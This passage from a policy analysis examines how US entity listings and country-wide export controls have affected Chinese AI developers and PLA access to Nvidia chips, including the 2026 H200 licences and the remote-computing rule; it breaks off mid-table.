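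iFlytek then moved its training to Huawei's Ascend chips. One of its executives said in 2025 that the Ascend 910B had at first been only 20 per cent as efficient as Nvidia's hardware for training a reasoning model, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The switch also delayed a model by some months. iFlytek has a commercial interest in presenting this as a success, but the first number is frank enough to be credible. Because it lost time and engineering effort more than customers, its revenue hides most of the cost.

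#### Zhipu

There is little evidence that being listed hurt Zhipu. Before its Hong Kong share sale, the company told investors that the BIS listing had not materially affected its business. Companies have good reason to say this in a prospectus, but they also face legal trouble if it is false. The claim could be true because country-wide controls had restricted the best chips more than two years before BIS listed Zhipu, and because Zhipu rents much of its computing power. In 2024 it spent 2.2 billion yuan on research, seven times its revenue, and roughly 70 per cent of that spending went on computing services.

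In March 2025, two months after Zhipu was listed, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into the company, and Shanghai funds added 1 billion in July. Together, these investments were almost nine times Zhipu's 2024 revenue. DeepSeek had just made the AI industry fashionable and cities were competing to attract AI companies, so Zhipu might have received the money without being listed.

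In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips. The same month it went public, valued at about $6.6 billion. By June its market value was $119 billion, according to Caproasia. The Entity List did not stop foreign investors, including Americans, from buying the shares in Hong Kong.

The listing may have hurt Zhipu despite the company's rise. Without it, Zhipu might have trained better models or won more foreign customers. But any such loss was small compared with the effect of investors' enthusiasm for Chinese AI, and it would be hard to detect in Zhipu's share price or revenue.

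### From companies to the whole industry

National data are even harder to connect to listings. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted technology fields compared with other fields. This is good evidence that some knowledge has stopped flowing, but because it covers whole fields, it can't separate the effects of the Entity List from those of chip controls, investment rules or generally worsening relations between the two countries.

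Judging by benchmark scores, the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were roughly three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. American restrictions, taken together, have therefore not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, though this comparison can't show how small the gap would be without them.

The three-month gap also doesn't show whether listing has worked, because other factors affect it. Country-wide controls limit every Chinese developer's access to the best chips, while smuggling, rented data centres and distillation help developers narrow the gap. The figure also compares only publicly available models, so it leaves out any that either side keeps private, and it doesn't measure cost. A Chinese developer could match an American model and still be unable to serve as many customers.

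A better test would compare how far Zhipu and unlisted Chinese developers lagged behind the frontier before and after January 2025. All of them face the chip controls, so if only Zhipu's lag grew, that would point to the listing. But with one listed company and a handful of rivals, a single good or bad model release could decide the result.

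## Have company lists kept AI technology from the Chinese military?

Company lists have mostly not kept AI technology from the Chinese military. Few of the PLA's AI suppliers are on an American list, and some organisations that BIS listed long ago still buy Nvidia chips from Chinese resellers, though usually only a few at a time. It is much less certain that the PLA would fall behind without those chips, because much military AI needs only a server or two.

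### Are the suppliers on the lists?

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), an early CSET study, identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA in 2020. At the time, American export controls and sanctions named only 8 per cent of them, or about 22.

The lists have grown a great deal since then, but many suppliers are still missing. McFaul and colleagues found that the "vast majority" of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data for 2023 and 2024 were not under American sanctions. The two studies sampled suppliers differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether coverage has improved.

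The lists cover the biggest suppliers better. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were SOEs or research institutions with defence ties, and BIS has listed parts of several of them. But a listing doesn't stop a supplier from selling to the PLA. CETC's Nanjing institute won five AI-related PLA contracts in the two years after BIS listed it. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, won four after it was listed in June 2022. Any harm to the PLA would come from worse or delayed products, which award notices don't show.

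Smaller suppliers are harder to cover with a list. The 174 organisations with at least three contracts won 45 per cent of the contracts. If BIS listed only those, it would miss the nearly 1,400 organisations that won the other 55 per cent, with one or two contracts each. Listing all 1,560 winners could roughly double the number of Chinese names on the Entity List, and it would still miss new winners the next year.

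The gap matters less for the best AI chips, which need a licence for any buyer in China, than for ordinary processors, graphics cards and test equipment. The military end-user rule can still cover sales of these products, but an exporter who doesn't find the buyer on the lists will often ship.

### Do they still get the chips?

The PLA was buying American AI chips well before the country-wide controls. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), another CSET study, identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and the study found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* reported that the evidence came from 11 contracts out of more than 20,000, all through contractors that the Commerce Department had not sanctioned.

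The largest collection of later records comes from WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a specific AI chip. These are the counts for four Nvidia models:

| Chip | Records | American rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
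| A800 | 70 | Licence needed since October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Licence needed since October 2023 |

Most of these records don't show that the military obtained the chips, despite the word "acquiring" in the title. A tender shows that a unit wanted a chip, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records don't indicate whether controlled items ever reached the military. Some of the A100 records presumably also date from before the country-wide control took effect in October 2022.

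Sitonholy, one of the four intermediaries that BIS listed in April 2024, won a contract in 2022 worth 780,000 yuan to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong. It was an "elite partner" of Nvidia at the time, so it could probably get the hardware, but no public record shows that it delivered. If it did, the listing came about two years too late to stop that order.

Records from universities are somewhat stronger, because some describe completed purchases. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records for Reuters. The most striking concern Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2001:

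| What it bought in 2026 | For | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Two H200s | Management school | 874,700 yuan |
| Seven months' use of eight H200s | Cybersecurity school | 441,700 yuan |
| The same again | Cybersecurity school | 441,000 yuan |
| Computing services using at least 24 A100s | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations | 375,000 yuan |

Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, bought four A800s in April. None of this proves military use. A management school may want H200s for ordinary research, but fluid-dynamics simulations at a university that works on missiles are more worrying.

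The records also contain little about where the chips came from. Some may have been smuggled and others imported lawfully. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in China in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them. Importers must keep listed organisations from using those chips, but a reseller in Xi'an that is selling only two may not check carefully who will use them.

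The Jinan supercomputing centre is a clearer test of what a listing adds. BIS listed the centre in April 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the centre still awarded a Tianjin company a contract worth 148,500 yuan for Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop AI computers. Ordinary Chinese customers can buy a DGX Spark lawfully, so the listing was the main legal barrier to that purchase. This is less clear for the graphics cards, because the contract notice doesn't specify whether they were the restricted version or the one Nvidia makes for China.

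The Chinese military can rent computing power without taking even a small delivery of chips. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time. The military sends its jobs to Paratera's data centre and the chips stay there, so customs officers have no shipment to the military to intercept.

The PLA also buys Chinese hardware. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, and contractors such as Shanxi 100 Trust fill such orders with Huawei-based servers. WireScreen found that some units requested servers from the Chinese brands Sugon and Inspur with Nvidia chips, which look like domestic purchases on paper.

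WireScreen concludes that the controls caused "friction", citing failed tenders, shortages and more use of shell companies. The university's rentals suggest that the friction is sometimes mild. The cybersecurity school rented eight H200 chips for seven months, or about 40,700 chip-hours, which works out to roughly 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour. That seems low for something very scarce, though a subsidy could explain part of it.

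### How much computing power does military AI need?

If a military task needs sixteen chips, it is almost impossible to stop by denying chips. If it needs ten thousand, denial could work. The time to train a model is roughly:

time = (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if training uses 40 per cent of its top speed. The PLA laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 wanted to use them with models including Qwen-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Further training on 100 million tokens of military text would take:

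(6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 10⁸) ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3,000 seconds

That is 50 minutes. Real projects are less efficient and repeat the training many times, but the laboratory could still finish in days. Training DeepSeek's V3 from scratch would take about sixteen years on the same sixteen chips and about ten days on 10,000 chips.

Running a finished model on a small scale also takes little hardware. One server with eight H200s, like those that Northwestern Polytechnical rents, has enough memory for the full version of DeepSeek's R1. A headquarters could use the model to summarise reports or translate intercepts. Some of the PLA's other requests also need little hardware. One cyber unit wanted servers with A100-class chips to run hashcat, a common password-cracking program. According to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, Business Insider found Nvidia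 products in requests for servers and a robotic dog. A robot of that size needs only a small onboard processor.

Other work does need a lot of computing power. Probasco and colleagues found projects to model the world's oceans, which would help the PLA detect submarines. Some of these projects came with separate requests for storage and computing. The New York Times found that would-be buyers of Nvidia chips included units that simulate nuclear explosions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The largest contract WireScreen found was worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) and was for a cluster of 474 servers. The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA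 university that BIS had listed in 2015.

NUDT is also the best historical case of a listing that caused a delay. In 2015 the university was about to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with new Intel processors. The United States refused to allow the sale and listed NUDT. NUDT designed its own accelerator chip instead and finished the upgrade two to three years late. Meanwhile, another Chinese institute had built a faster supercomputer entirely with Chinese processors. The denial delayed one machine but also gave China a reason to replace Intel processors. Replacing them is harder today because American rules now restrict chip factories and their equipment as well as chips.

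Nvidia says that denying its chips to the PLA would make no difference. Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, and a spokesperson told The Wire China that China has plenty of domestic chips for military use, dismissing the PLA's purchases as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". That number looks low given that a single request can be for sixteen, and if Chinese chips were just as good for every purpose, PLA units would have little reason to keep requesting Nvidia's by name. But Nvidia is probably right that the PLA could do much of its current work without Nvidia chips. Contractors already install DeepSeek on Huawei hardware for the PLA, and using a slower chip is only a minor inconvenience for jobs that take an hour.

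The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, takes nearly the opposite view. Stan reported that the commission's annual report in November 2026 found that Chinese chips still lag and that the gap in computing power is "substantial", largely because of export controls. That finding covers all the controls together, and the country-wide ones probably account for most of the effect. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* goes further and argues that the AI capabilities the PLA wants are viable because of advanced semiconductors, which are often American-designed. It relies on CSET's procurement research, which can show what the PLA asked for but not whether the systems worked or would have failed on other chips.

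The argument for denying chips is strongest for models that the PLA uses but doesn't train, because Alibaba and DeepSeek need thousands of chips to train them. A list of PLA suppliers would not restrict that training, so BIS would have to list the developers themselves.

### Why known suppliers stay off the lists

BIS needs only reasonable cause based on specific facts to list a company, and a public notice that the company has sold the PLA a targeting system would seem to meet that standard. The harder part is finding the notice, reading the Chinese, working out which of several similarly named companies won the contract, and persuading the other departments.

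BIS has few people for this work. Its 2024 budget of about $190 million had to cover licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every country, and it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It is therefore unlikely to prioritise a $170,000 contract for drone software in Chengdu.

Suppliers can also change faster than BIS can investigate them. WireScreen traced 374 firms behind the transactions it studied, from large listed companies to one-employee shells that existed only to bid for one buyer. Some changed their registered names in a single day from that of a food trader to that of a GPU seller. Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which somewhat limits the use of new suppliers, but an old food company with a new name may still qualify.

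Listing a small supplier may not be worth the effort, because a firm that buys its Nvidia cards from another Chinese reseller has no American supplier to lose. Officials may also prefer watching a known supplier to listing it and having the PLA find another. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, thinks the ways buyers adapt to the controls are themselves valuable intelligence. That is a sensible reason to leave some companies unlisted, but officials could also use it as an excuse, and outsiders would have no way to check.

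### The decision on DeepSeek

The White House has held back some listings that BIS had prepared. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the interagency committee had approved more than 100 additions to the Entity List the year before, including DeepSeek and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek was apparently still off the list in early December.

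A listing would have hurt DeepSeek less than the publicity suggests. It would probably have ended DeepSeek's chance of buying H200s under licence, but it would not have removed the company's published models from PLA servers or stopped a contractor from installing later ones. CXMT had more to lose, because it makes its memory chips on American machines that need parts and servicing for years. CXMT also matters to AI because every AI chip needs a great deal of memory.

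Critics of the delay have a good case about the other companies. The committee decided that more than 100 companies were risky enough to list, but most of them did not then appear on the public list. An American supplier could have sold them equipment in good faith for a year or more. BIS may have warned particular suppliers by private letter, but that would not have reached suppliers it didn't know about.

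The delay also makes the list harder to interpret. Exporters, universities and investors treat a company's absence from the list as weak evidence that it is safe, but DeepSeek's absence seems to reflect trade negotiations.

The administration has still listed some companies. The Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD the same month, and BIS listed Megaspeed in November. But the Pentagon's list doesn't restrict exports, and all the addresses in BIS's notice were in Southeast Asia. Both listings were easier during a truce than restricting exports to a famous Chinese developer.

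### Chinese retaliation and the case for restraint

American industry depends on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, drones and missiles, and China refines around 90 per cent of the world's supply. When China began to require export licences for several of them in April 2025, factories elsewhere soon ran short. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that May. China threatened much wider controls in October 2025, which helped to produce the truce in which Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule.

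China has its own lists. On 22 June 2026 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, according to *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry said it was responding to the Pentagon's additions to its list of Chinese military companies. The ten include Oshkosh Defense, which makes military vehicles, the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ban also applies to anyone in another country who passes on dual-use goods from China to them.

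This measure was stronger than the one it answered, which did not restrict exports. The targets also look deliberately chosen, because MP Materials and USA Rare Earth are trying to build a supply of rare earths and magnets outside China that would weaken Beijing's leverage.

The case against listing a company like DeepSeek is therefore fairly strong. Country-wide controls already limit its access to the best chips, its models are free to download, and there is little public evidence that it works directly for the PLA. If Beijing responded to a listing by cutting off magnet exports, American weapons makers might suffer more than the PLA. Huang adds that continued sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, but that argument is weaker while Beijing is telling state-owned enterprises to stop using American chips.

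Holding off on a listing is harder to defend when the company knowingly equips a missile unit. It also gives Beijing a reason to threaten rare-earth supplies the next time BIS considers a listing, at least until other countries can make enough magnets. And it has only partly eased trade tensions, since China banned exports to the ten American organisations while the DeepSeek listing was still on hold.

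## Is it better to separate the actors or to restrict the whole country?

A country-wide control spares officials and exporters most of the work of telling Chinese companies apart, but it restricts companies that have never worked for the PLA. The United States has combined the two approaches in several ways. It restricted the best AI chips for all of China in 2022, later began licensing some of them for approved customers, and in November 2026 extended its controls to rented computing power, with an exemption for one commercial use.

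### The controls of October 2022

Before October 2022, a Chinese company could buy nearly any AI chip unless BIS had listed the company or the exporter knew of a military purpose. The 7 October rule put powerful chips and computers containing them on the Commerce Control List. According to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*, it also required licences for goods going to Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and extended American jurisdiction over some foreign-made items. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the policy a "genuine landmark".

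Kot notes that BIS pointed to the PLA's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Under the new rule, exporters needed a licence for the chips even if a supercomputing centre wanted them for weather forecasts.

BIS measures a chip's power with a simple product, which it now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

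Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 5,000. The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 only just met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it lawfully until BIS dropped the connection-speed condition in October 2023.

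A country-wide rule also goes out of date, because engineers design chips around it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It also describes the Huawei phone of September 2023, which contained a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the limits on chipmaking were supposed to allow. BIS (2024) nonetheless called its approach "more durable and effective" than relying only on named organisations and case-by-case reviews, and it may well be right.

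### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under the revised limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The administration agreed to allow sales that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

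On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) followed in January. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, the exporter has to meet conditions that BIS set out in the rule:

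- **Performance.** The chip's TPP must be below 21,000. This lets in the H200 and AMD's MI325X but keeps out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received.
- **Route.** The chips must leave from the United States, after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample. As TSMC makes them in Taiwan, they first have to enter the country, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff.
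- **Users.** The exporter certifies that the chips are not for a military end user and that no organisation on the Entity List is a party to the sale. Neither may get remote access to them.
- **Models.** A buyer that rents out computing power, or its customer, may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The condition on users separates actors again within a country-wide control, but the exporter certifies who the buyer is. BIS can check the certificate and ask other departments. It expected only about 100 extra applications a year, though a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips and a long list of cloud customers.

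The condition on models could matter more to the PLA, which mostly gets Chinese models by downloading them. Read literally, the condition would stop Alibaba from publishing a version of Qwen trained on licensed H200s, because publishing it gives everyone the weights. The condition would be very hard to enforce, since Alibaba also trains on other chips and outsiders can't tell from a finished model which chips were used to train it.

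### Who was approved, and what arrived

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally confidential licensing figures for December 2025 to May 2026, in what the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control act. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26 per cent. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the figures for four of the buyers:

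| Buyer | Chips approved | Joined the Pentagon's 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, found it "astonishing" that designated Chinese military companies had received over 30 per cent of the chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The four buyers account for 31 per cent of the total, but the records described the chips as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May, and three of the four companies joined the Pentagon's list only after the approvals. Tencent, with 17 per cent, supports McGuire's argument better because it was already listed. The White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the PLA also predates the approvals, so officials could at least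 have known of the concern.

Other details suggest weak vetting. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found that both had empty offices. It isn't clear whether BIS approved sales involving them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

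Nvidia replied that the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out to CNBC that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. That is a fair reply to the charge that BIS approved everything, but it doesn't show that BIS chose the right chips to approve.

State ownership apparently did not disqualify a buyer. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported that a unit of ZTE, the partly state-owned telecoms company, was among the latest buyers to get approval.

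Far fewer chips reached their buyers. In July the head of BIS told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia made its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, and that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had no current plans to ship more. Around 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not allowed large-scale imports.

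Those figures are hard to reconcile. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, sales of $2.4 billion amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

Hong Kong is a convenient place to keep the chips, because Beijing wants most of them held outside the mainland and American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A company could therefore use chips there without Beijing's permission to import them or an American licence to put them in a third country.

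### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, section 744.24 of the EAR, controls the chips instead of the rental. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. BIS reviews applications case by case.

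In the text that BIS published, these data centres can be anywhere ("wherever located"), while the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Some press reports misstate the location. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes restrictions on data centres "in arms-embargoed nations".

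Data centres inside the United States seem to be an exception in practice, because selling chips to them is not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes a bill in Congress that would clarify BIS's authority over foreign access to computing power hosted in America.

The control applies above 12,000,000 TPP. The official definition of TPP, reposted by the logistics company Gomsa (2026), takes a chip's highest value and ignores the speed-up that some chips get from skipping zeros. On that basis, an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

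989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold of 760 H100s equals 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, that many H100s could train DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. The threshold is low enough to hamper a leading developer, which wants to train faster than that and run experiments at the same time. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia that served the start-up INF Tech were about seven times the threshold. But a PLA contractor renting sixteen H100s would use only about 2 per cent of it.

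Operators can't get under the threshold just by splitting the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes, even when the current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

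BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend videos, but its supplier needs a licence if ByteDance wants to train a chatbot on them. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, so a state-owned company with an online shop could presumably use it too.

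Separating uses in this way suits companies that do many things, but someone has to check how the chips are used. This can be hard because some recommender systems now resemble language models in design and run on the same hardware. An operator can see who has rented the chips and how busy they are, but may not be able to tell which kind of model is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

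The American rules now treat the same Chinese company differently depending on where and how it gets its H200s:

| Arrangement | American policy |
|---|---|
| Its own chips in China | Licence needed; case by case if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Its own chips in a third country | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| More than 12,000,000 TPP rented abroad | Supplier of the chips needs a licence; case by case |
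| Less than that rented abroad | No licence needed under section 744.24 |

If the aim is to keep chips from the PLA, the first two rows are the wrong way round, because Chinese officials can reach a data centre in Shanghai more easily than one in Norway. The difference between the rows makes more sense as a way to collect the tariff and have the chips tested in America.

### Why it is so hard to tell the uses apart

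In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a theory of why governments struggle to reach arms control agreements on some technologies. The difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses look alike, outsiders need intrusive inspections to detect cheating. When the technology is deeply embedded, those inspections expose many secrets unrelated to cheating. Agreement is hardest when both conditions hold.

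AI chips fit that description closely. An American inspector with enough access to tell whether Alibaba was training a shopping assistant or a targeting system would also see Alibaba's code and perhaps its customers' data. Beijing would be reluctant to allow this even if Alibaba had nothing to hide, and Washington would probably be as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into Amazon.

Kot applies the theory to China, where the state's hold over private firms and the ties between civilian and military industry add to foreigners' doubts. This creates a "security dilemma", in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Washington restricts chips because it can't tell what they'll be used for, and Beijing responds by directing its companies towards national self-reliance, which makes those companies look even less independent to Washington.

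The theory explains why officials might give up on separating the actors, but other motives could have produced the same policy. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the 2022 controls were aimed at China's military capacity and that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling". CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by contrast, says their first rationale was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". If the United States wants to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, it has no reason to separate Alibaba from a missile institute, however easy that might be. Much of the debate about separation is a disagreement about whether that is the aim.

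### The case for treating all Chinese companies alike

Supporters of uniform treatment argue that AI technology is dual-use, that the Chinese state can compel any firm to hand it over, and that lists of restricted organisations are always late.

AI is dual-use, which is a stronger reason to restrict the whole country's access to large quantities of chips than to small ones. A PLA laboratory may well get the few chips it needs under any system, whereas commercial developers need thousands to train the models that the PLA downloads.

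The Chinese state can compel firms, as its regulatory campaign of 2020 to 2022 showed. This power matters less for the things the PLA is known to use, because officials can get DeepSeek's published models without coercion and contractors compete to install them. It would matter much more for a closed model, a large computing cluster or a team of engineers, though there is little public evidence of the state forcing a private AI firm to give the PLA any of these. Such evidence may come too late for a government that waits for it, so the risk is a reasonable argument for caution with the largest clusters, but a poor one for refusing a carmaker a few servers.

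Good evidence shows that lists lag behind. Nettrix built servers for more than five years before BIS listed it, and officials approved a DeepSeek listing that never took effect. But the country-wide controls also left out the A800 for a year and most rented computing power for four years. Uniform controls still have the advantage, because BIS can close such gaps for every buyer with one rule, whereas a list needs a new entry for every new company. Politics can also weaken uniform controls, as when BIS loosened the H200 policy as part of the same thaw with Beijing that has kept DeepSeek off the Entity List.

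### The case for separating them

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, warned American officials against treating military-civil fusion as an accomplished fact. They saw a large gap between Beijing's ambitions and its achievements, and wanted more precise responses. The later procurement data partly supports them, since newcomers still face high barriers to PLA work. But published models weaken their argument, because the PLA can now benefit from a civilian firm even if fusion fails and the two have no contact.

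Sam Bresnick, a researcher on CSET's procurement study, told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by CSET, "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy." He was discussing Washington's options more broadly, including sanctions on Chinese institutions and limited cooperation with them. Bresnick and his co-author McFaul support at least one broad control, limiting Chinese developers' access to chips. The ease of broad controls is also an advantage, especially for small exporters.

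The case for separation rests partly on the harm that uniform controls clearly do to innocent trade. Most Chinese demand for AI chips is commercial, and Nvidia lost billions of dollars when the H20 rules changed. With the recommender exemption, BIS in effect admitted that a control on everything would cover a lot of harmless computing. The overall loss is harder to judge. Nvidia still gets about 9.5 per cent of its revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong, according to Inquisitr, and Rasgon called its H200 shipments there "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

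Critics also argue that uniform controls push private firms towards the state, because a company that can't buy from Nvidia depends more on Huawei and on government help. Small contractors such as Shanxi 100 Trust fit this account. But 2026 was a fairly good test of the opposite policy, and the results were discouraging. Washington approved hundreds of thousands of chips for private firms, Beijing held most of them back to protect its own chip industry, and DeepSeek took state money anyway. The earlier controls may already have done the damage by convincing Beijing that it could never rely on American suppliers. Listing firms individually can also push them towards the state, since government subsidies to listed companies rose in the year they were listed.

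The effect on allies has been more complicated than critics predicted. The United States acted alone in October 2022, but a year later the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) saw stronger alignment with key partners. Japan and the Netherlands had by then restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines, and Washington rewarded them with exemptions from some American rules, according to CSIS. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 controls as a bet that partners would eventually stop resisting, and those two countries largely did.

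Allies and other partners object more when the restrictions fall on them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export chips almost anywhere, and the Trump administration dropped it that May amid protests from industry and foreign governments. The rule of November 2026 may draw similar objections. It requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse status in its export rules. These measures result from trying to stop Chinese companies using other countries' data centres, not from treating those companies alike. A system that separated Chinese companies would still need Singapore's help to find out who was renting the chips.

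### Other ways to design the control

#### Approved customers

A government can refuse everyone by default and approve the customers it trusts. This deals with shell companies better than a blacklist does, because a new company with no record starts out excluded and gains nothing by changing its name.

BIS tried to separate the actors in 2007, with a rule that restricted sales for military use in China and created a "validated end user" programme. The programme let approved civilian companies receive certain goods without individual licences. The chipmaker SMIC was among the first five. Within months of the first approvals, the Wisconsin Project argued that two of the other four had military connections. In 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing the company's ties to China's military industry.

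BIS later wrote similar rules for data centres outside China. The version reproduced by CustomsMobile requires an approved operator, including its parent, subsidiaries and staff, to be "free of ties" to military end users. In China, a literal reading of that requirement would exclude almost any large cloud company or telecom operator. Under a looser test, someone would have to decide how much military business is too much, the same judgement that makes the military end-user rule hard to apply.

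The H200 licences work much like an approved-customer list. They show that the quality of such a list depends on how well the companies are vetted, and that it will include some companies that another department considers military.

#### Tiers of evidence

Another design would match the restrictions to the strength of the evidence. One version, using organisations whose military links are fairly well documented, might look like this:

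| Evidence | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
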